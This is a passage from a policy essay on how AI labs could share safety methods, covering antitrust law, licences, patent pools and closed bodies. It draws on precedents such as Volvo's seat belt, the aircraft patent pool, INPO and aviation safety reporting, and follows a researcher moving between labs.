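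Just Security's writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, so they are not neutral, though they concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. The labs also have an interest in blaming antitrust law, since it is a more respectable reason for silence than wanting to stay ahead. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, a supporter from the advocacy group Encode AI says that with legal protection, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". Google also endorsed the bill.

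The labs' conduct suggests that antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than some of them claim. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and three competitors are planning a standards body, all without an antitrust exemption. But these are prominent projects that senior managers could have lawyers check in advance, so they don't show that a safety researcher at one lab feels free to call a counterpart at another about a failed experiment.

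The labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Opponents suspect that the labs want protection from competition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) describes an attack on the idea by two Republican senators. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

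These suspicions have some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology. Large labs could similarly agree to call a safeguard "not ready" because none of them wants to pay for it.

Antitrust experts mostly prefer guidance to a new statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published the views of a politically mixed panel, and almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that the rule of reason is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One member feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, and noted that agencies can change their guidance more easily. Just Security argues that guidance can't bind private plaintiffs or state law. After the agencies issued a reassuring statement on cybersecurity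 in 2014, Congress still found it necessary to pass the 2015 act.

The Chamber asked its panel about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which are also the main worry of the labs' critics. Sharing a classifier is much easier to defend, because each lab remains free to release whatever it likes. Congress could pass the part of the bill on exchanges without the part on delays, which would meet most of the objections and still cover the sharing that spreads safety methods. If labs only exchange methods, quick guidance from the agencies might be enough, since such exchanges are probably lawful already.

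### What the bill would change for the researcher

The bill would not protect the researcher if she leaves Lab A for Lab B without Lab A's agreement to share. Lab A would sue her under trade secret law or her NDA, and the bill affects neither. This applies to all five items in the running example, including the test set. An antitrust exemption removes a reason for Lab A to refuse permission, but Lab A can still refuse.

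The bill could matter more if Lab A wants to help. It defines "assistance" to include personnel as well as software, hardware and data, so Lab A could lend her to Lab B for a few months to install the bioweapons classifier. She would remain Lab A's employee and could pass on her unwritten know-how, with Lab A's permission to disclose what the project needed. Lab A could arrange this now, but its lawyers might approve the loan sooner if the bill became law.

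The bill's internal controls could also restrict people at Lab B. An engineer who learned the classifier's rules from her might have to stay off related product work, much as in a clean-room arrangement. If she later joined Lab B permanently, the lab would have to decide whether the same limits applied to her.

The bill would change even less for a move to a university, because antitrust law seldom restricts agreements between Lab A and an organisation that doesn't compete with it.

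## A safety commons, and what other industries built

A licence lets one lab use another's method. If six labs each wanted the others' safety methods, fifteen pairs of companies would have to negotiate as many as thirty licences. A safety commons is a body of safety methods that all members, or everyone, may use under one agreed set of terms, which replaces these separate licences. It can take four forms.

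In open publication, a lab releases a paper, dataset or program to everyone, usually with a licence that sets the terms of use. In a patent pledge, an owner promises not to enforce certain patents, or to enforce them only in self-defence. Members of a patent pool license their patents to one another on standard terms. Members of a closed body share information with each other that they all promise to keep from outsiders.

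| Form | Restraints it removes | Restraints it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Trade secret and NDA claims over what the owner publishes, and copyright if the licence covers it | Patents, unless the licence covers them, and secrecy for everything unpublished |
| Patent pledge | The threat of a patent suit, for users who meet its conditions | Trade secrets, NDAs and copyright |
| Patent pool | Patent claims between members | Trade secrets, NDAs and copyright, and usually patent claims against outsiders |
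| Closed body | Trade secret and NDA claims over what members share for the agreed purpose | Patents, unless members license them, and secrecy towards outsiders |

The owner of a method has to agree to share it in every case. A researcher can't put her old employer's method into a commons herself, and a commons doesn't release her from a non-compete.

### Volvo's seat belt

Nils Bohlin designed ejection seats and their belts for the aircraft maker Saab until Volvo lured him away to develop a belt for cars, according to the German patent office's article *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Volvo therefore got its most famous safety device partly by hiring someone with experience from another company. Bohlin ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips, joined beside the hip, so that a driver could fasten both with one hand. Volvo applied for a Swedish patent in August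 1958 and introduced the belt in 1959.

The popular story is less clear about what Volvo then gave away. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* describes the patent as "given for free to the world". Volvo Cars' *Safety* refers to the company "waiving its patent rights", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* says that Volvo made the design free for all car makers, apparently around 1963. These could be different legal acts. A free licence can have conditions, and the owner can sue anyone who breaks them, while a full waiver gives up the right to sue. A lab that relied on a similar promise today would want it in writing, because a company's new owners can abandon a public statement more easily than a signed licence.

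The gift worked well partly because the patent was the only real obstacle. Any engineer could see how the belt worked by looking at one. If Lab A waived a patent on its reward hacking fix, other labs still wouldn't know the data mix the fix used.

Both Volvo companies credit the belt with saving more than a million lives. Even if the figure is right, it measures the value of the belt, not of making the patent free, since other car makers might have paid for a licence or designed around the patent. Free access also didn't get people to wear belts. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but only about 60 percent did. A fine of 40 marks, introduced in August 1984, raised the rate above 90 percent. A lab that doesn't want to annoy its customers could similarly leave a free bioweapons classifier unused.

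### The aircraft patent pool

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent described twisting an aeroplane's wings to keep it level. The brothers claimed it also covered the wing flaps of their competitor Glenn Curtiss, and sued in 1909. Orville Wright won in 1914, but Curtiss changed the controls slightly, which forced the Wright company to start a new case (Bittlingmayer, 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*). The patent's next owner, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 per aeroplane from manufacturers, some of whom hesitated to accept military contracts for fear of a lawsuit.

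The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take the patents. Wright-Martin then accepted a pool on much less generous terms than it had wanted. On July 24, the manufacturers set up an association to run the pool, which soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

Each member licensed all its patents on aircraft structures, present and future, to the others. It paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aeroplane it built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss's company and $25 to the association. After a public outcry over an "aircraft trust", the association halved the royalties. Members could use later patents free unless three arbitrators decided that an invention was a radical advance or had cost enough to deserve payment. Of 159 patents submitted to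 them between 1929 and 1935, the arbitrators refused payment for 87 and awarded cash for 51. A member could leave, but its existing patents stayed in the pool.

In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, Katznelson and Howells (2015) dispute historians' usual account that the pool rescued an industry paralysed by patents. They argue that officials invented the paralysis to get cheap licences for aircraft the government was buying. In their summary, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they say that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning in court. The pool cut the Wright royalty to about 1 percent, while a law that Congress passed the same year treated 5 percent as fair for a patent owned by an enemy.

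Katznelson and Howells doubted that Wright-Martin ever threatened to sue manufacturers that refused to pay at least $10,000 a year. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), a reply by a technology trade association's patent lawyer, cites a December 1916 New York Times report of that demand and a trade magazine's complaint that most American manufacturers couldn't afford it.

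The threat was real, but it came only months before the pool, so it doesn't show that patents had held the industry back since 1906. Curtiss had built the country's leading aircraft business in the meantime. AI labs are in a similar but milder position, since no leading lab is known to have enforced a patent on a safety method. A pool would mostly protect them against future suits.

The pool's effect on invention is also disputed. Katznelson and Howells note that patenting declined and sales barely grew in the following decade, though the end of the war and a glut of surplus aircraft would have hurt sales anyway. In 1972 the Justice Department sued the members for weakening competition in research, and they dissolved the pool in 1975. Bittlingmayer doubts the pool did much harm, because its patents made up only 7.8 percent of new American aerospace patents from 1968 to 1972 and its members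 competed fiercely. Douglas's share of the American passenger airline fleet, for example, fell from 93 percent in 1944 to 27 percent in 1965.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, American utilities had generally run their nuclear plants without much contact with each other. A presidential commission told them to set and police their own standards, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects plants and passes on what it learns.

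According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), members must keep INPO's reports confidential and use them to improve their plants, not to gain a competitive advantage. They are also supposed to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, and there were 22 members at the time of the report.

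The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. The commission described inspection teams of about twenty people who spent two weeks at each site every two years. A third of each team was on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and another third came from other plants for that one inspection, so they took ideas home. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting.

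The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's evaluations and charges less to insure plants with better grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and would probably lose its cover.

INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had been sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. But INPO did not replace the regulator. GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections.

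In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By 2007, the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate its effect from those of tighter regulation and growing experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study tried to model INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns.

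INPO has had more trouble with companies that compete on technology. Utilities share their experience of running plants, which few of them could use to take each other's customers, but many newer companies are designing reactors to sell. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, acknowledged that these companies want to protect their intellectual property and said INPO was drawing up NDAs so that it could at least talk to some of them. The National Commission expected similar difficulties in offshore drilling, where technology varied more between companies than in nuclear power and inspections might reveal their secrets. Oil executives also wanted assurance that a joint safety effort wouldn't lead to antitrust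 claims.

### Aviation's protected reports

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but agrees not to use the reports to punish people. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA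 generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

ASRS protects pilots from their regulator, but an equivalent for AI researchers would need to protect them from the labs they report on. If a researcher reported that a penalty scheme had failed at Lab A, removing her name might not be enough to protect her, because few people would know about the experiment.

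A second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), collects safety data from companies. The FAA and the industry launched it in October 2007, according to ASIAS's own history. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data, so airlines can learn about common hazards without handing their records to competitors. By 2017 the commercial airline part of ASIAS covered more than 99 percent of American air carrier operations, according to NBAA (2017), a business aviation association. NBAA (2019) counted 47 airlines, 88 business operators, 12 universities and five manufacturers as participants.

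Federal law lets the FAA withhold volunteered safety information from the public, even from freedom of information requests. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would apply this protection to a new body that grew out of ASIAS's executive board. The protection would last indefinitely and cover information about both hazards and remedies, including how companies implemented recommended fixes, which would remain voluntary, and whether those fixes worked. It would not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

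It is hard to say how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. MITRE credits an earlier partnership, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with the often-cited 83 percent fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights in the ten years after 1997. ASIAS began only at the end of that period.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI labs

Volvo could give its patent away without anyone's cooperation, but the other arrangements needed companies to keep taking part. It helped when companies shared a reputation or an insurer, when a government with real power backed the arrangement, and when companies could share knowledge without giving away their products.

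AI labs only partly share a reputation. A disaster caused by one lab's model could bring strict rules for all of them, much as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility. But a smaller failure could send customers to a competitor, and a lab can advertise itself as the safer choice. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, had little to gain from an accident at another company's plant, and federal law makes all of them help pay for a large one.

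The labs have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer either. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. If insurers won't cover a risk, they can't offer lower premiums to companies that manage it well. The labs could set up a mutual insurer, but it would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

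Government pressure was crucial in two of the precedents. Wright-Martin joined the aircraft pool under threat of losing its patent, and the NRC could shut down a plant that ignored INPO. Congress has given no agency comparable powers to license and inspect AI developers. The EU's AI Office probably comes closest, since it can demand information about the most capable models and restrict their sale in Europe. It could encourage a commons by treating membership as evidence that a lab manages its risks properly.

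Some safety knowledge is easier to separate from the product than others. Lab A could share its bioweapons classifier, or a description of an attack on it, without revealing how it trains its main model. Its internal test set is fairly separable too. The reward hacking fix is harder to separate because it is part of how Lab A makes a better product, which puts Lab A in much the same position as a start-up with a new reactor design. The engineers at self-driving car companies who treated crash data as a competitive asset had a similar problem.

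A commons for AI labs should therefore start with incidents, tests and misuse safeguards. Labs would be most likely to join a commons with that scope, but it would leave out some of the methods they most want from each other.

### What AI developers have already opened

Several leading labs publish safety material under open licences. Anthropic released its 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and why, under Creative Commons' CC0 dedication. This means Anthropic gave up its copyright as far as the law allows, so another lab may copy the document, change it and train its own models on it without asking. CC0 expressly does not waive patent rights. The constitution describes the intended behaviour in much more detail than the training used to produce it.

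Evaluation tools usually come with ordinary software licences. Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI agent tests another model in simulated conversations, has the MIT licence. So does Inspect, a widely used testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, but it doesn't mention patents, so a user who needs a patent licence has to argue that the MIT licence implies one.

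OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a policy the user writes, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence also covers each contributor's patents on what it contributed, but a user who files a patent suit over the software loses those patent rights. Lab B could build a bioweapons classifier with these models, but it would have to write the policy itself. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers have a more restrictive licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. That could exclude some of the labs whose models reach the most people.

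An open licence doesn't guarantee that anyone examines or maintains a tool. Hall and colleagues cite a security expert's warning that open code becomes safer only if people study it and developers fix flaws promptly. They also cite the concern that people who benefit from open software have too little incentive to work on it.

OpenAI has also pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't bring or threaten claims against OpenAI or its users, help others do so, or engage in activity that harms them. The last condition is so vague that a direct competitor might not want to rely on the pledge. A court could enforce the pledge against OpenAI if someone had reasonably relied on it, but a signed licence would be safer. PatentVest found that none of OpenAI's patent families covers an alignment method, so the pledge probably opens up very little safety research at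 present.

No leading lab has announced a patent pool for safety methods. If the labs wanted one, they could model it on the Open Invention Network, whose members license to each other the patents that cover a published list of Linux software. A similar list of safety methods would let a lab join without licensing its whole patent portfolio. A lab would probably accept a list that included misuse classifiers but object to one that included reinforcement learning.

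Trusted intermediaries already do some related work. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate and keeps the official test questions secret so developers can't train on them. ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google and other companies helped found in 2025, gives away tools for moderating content and protecting children online. The Frontier Model Forum passes information about threats between its members. None of them collects the labs' unpublished training methods, which an INPO for AI would have to do to spread something like the reward hacking fix.

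### Who would pay, and who could join

INPO's members pay dues based on how many plants and reactors they have, and its 2007 budget was $81.6 million. An AI body could charge by revenue or by computing power used for training, which would let universities and small labs join cheaply. Most of the aircraft pool's fees went to the owners of two important patents. By 1933, the Wright and Curtiss companies had received $2 million each, while all the other patent holders together had received only $360,000. A lab with one outstanding method might insist on a similarly large share of the fees.

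Bittlingmayer works out when a company would join a royalty-free pool instead of selling licences. In slightly simplified notation, it joins if

αG + L < (1 − β)R

G is what the company's patents are worth to the other members, and α is the share of G it could have collected in royalties. L is the value the company's patents lose when others use them freely. R is what the other members' patents are worth to the company, and β is the share of R it would have kept after paying royalties. The left side is what the company gives up by joining, and the right side is what it gains.

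In his example, α and β are both 3/8, because high royalties would put off some users and waste a quarter of the benefit. If L is zero, the company joins when R is more than 60 percent of G. The same reasoning works for secret methods. Suppose Lab A's methods are worth 10 to the other labs. If Lab A would lose no sales by sharing them, it joins when the other labs' methods are worth more than 6 to it. If the shared methods include the reward hacking fix and Lab A would lose 2 in sales to improved competitors, the threshold rises to 9.2.

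A lab that is well ahead will therefore stay out unless an insurer or regulator gives it another reason to join. Labs that are about equal have good reason to share. All labs can more easily share methods like the bioweapons classifier, for which L is small.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need different methods. A separate classifier does little for them, because a user can run the model without it. They would benefit more from training methods, including the reward hacking fix. Releasing a model's weights wouldn't expose such a method, but many of these developers also publish detailed technical reports, and a closed body would have to restrict what they wrote about methods they got from other members.

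The nuclear industry shows that a closed body can include Chinese companies. INPO runs one of the regional centres of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl. Its members include China Huaneng Group and State Power Investment Corporation, and according to Gallier, its staff visit an advanced Chinese reactor several times a year. However, American and Chinese AI developers compete for customers, unlike American and Chinese utilities. American export controls might also restrict sharing unpublished technical details with a Chinese lab.

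Leaving Chinese developers out would weaken a commons for misuse safeguards, since anyone refused by other models could turn to Chinese ones. A sensible compromise would be to publish the general design of a safeguard and reserve for members only the details that help people evade it.

### What a commons would let the researcher do

If Lab A published its fix in full under a licence like Apache 2.0, the researcher could use the general idea, the settings and the list of failed variants at Lab B from her first day. She could do the same at a university and publish the results. Lab A would be unwise to publish the test set. It could instead give the set to an intermediary such as MLCommons, which would test Lab B's model and report the score without showing anyone the tasks.

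A patent pledge would help her much less. As long as Lab B met the pledge's conditions, she could run the method in Lab A's published paper without risking a patent suit, but she still couldn't mention the unpublished settings. A patent pool would have the same effect if Lab B were a member. A university would have to join the pool or get its own licence.

A closed body would help most with the knowledge in her head. If both labs were members and Lab A had contributed the fix, she could explain to Lab B's team why thirty-seven of the forty variants failed, which written results might not make clear. She could discuss only what Lab A had contributed, so the body would need a register she could check. A ban like INPO's on using shared information for competitive advantage would be a problem, because Lab B would be selling a better coding tool as soon as it applied the fix. The same ban would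 work well for the bioweapons classifier. If she worked at a university, she could use whatever the body shared with the university but might not be able to publish it.

She might not even need to change jobs. Lab A could lend her to the body for 18 months, as utilities lend engineers to INPO, and she could review how each member deals with reward hacking. She would give each lab advice drawn from all the others, and return to Lab A having learned a good deal that it didn't know. The other labs would have to trust her not to share their training settings when she got back.
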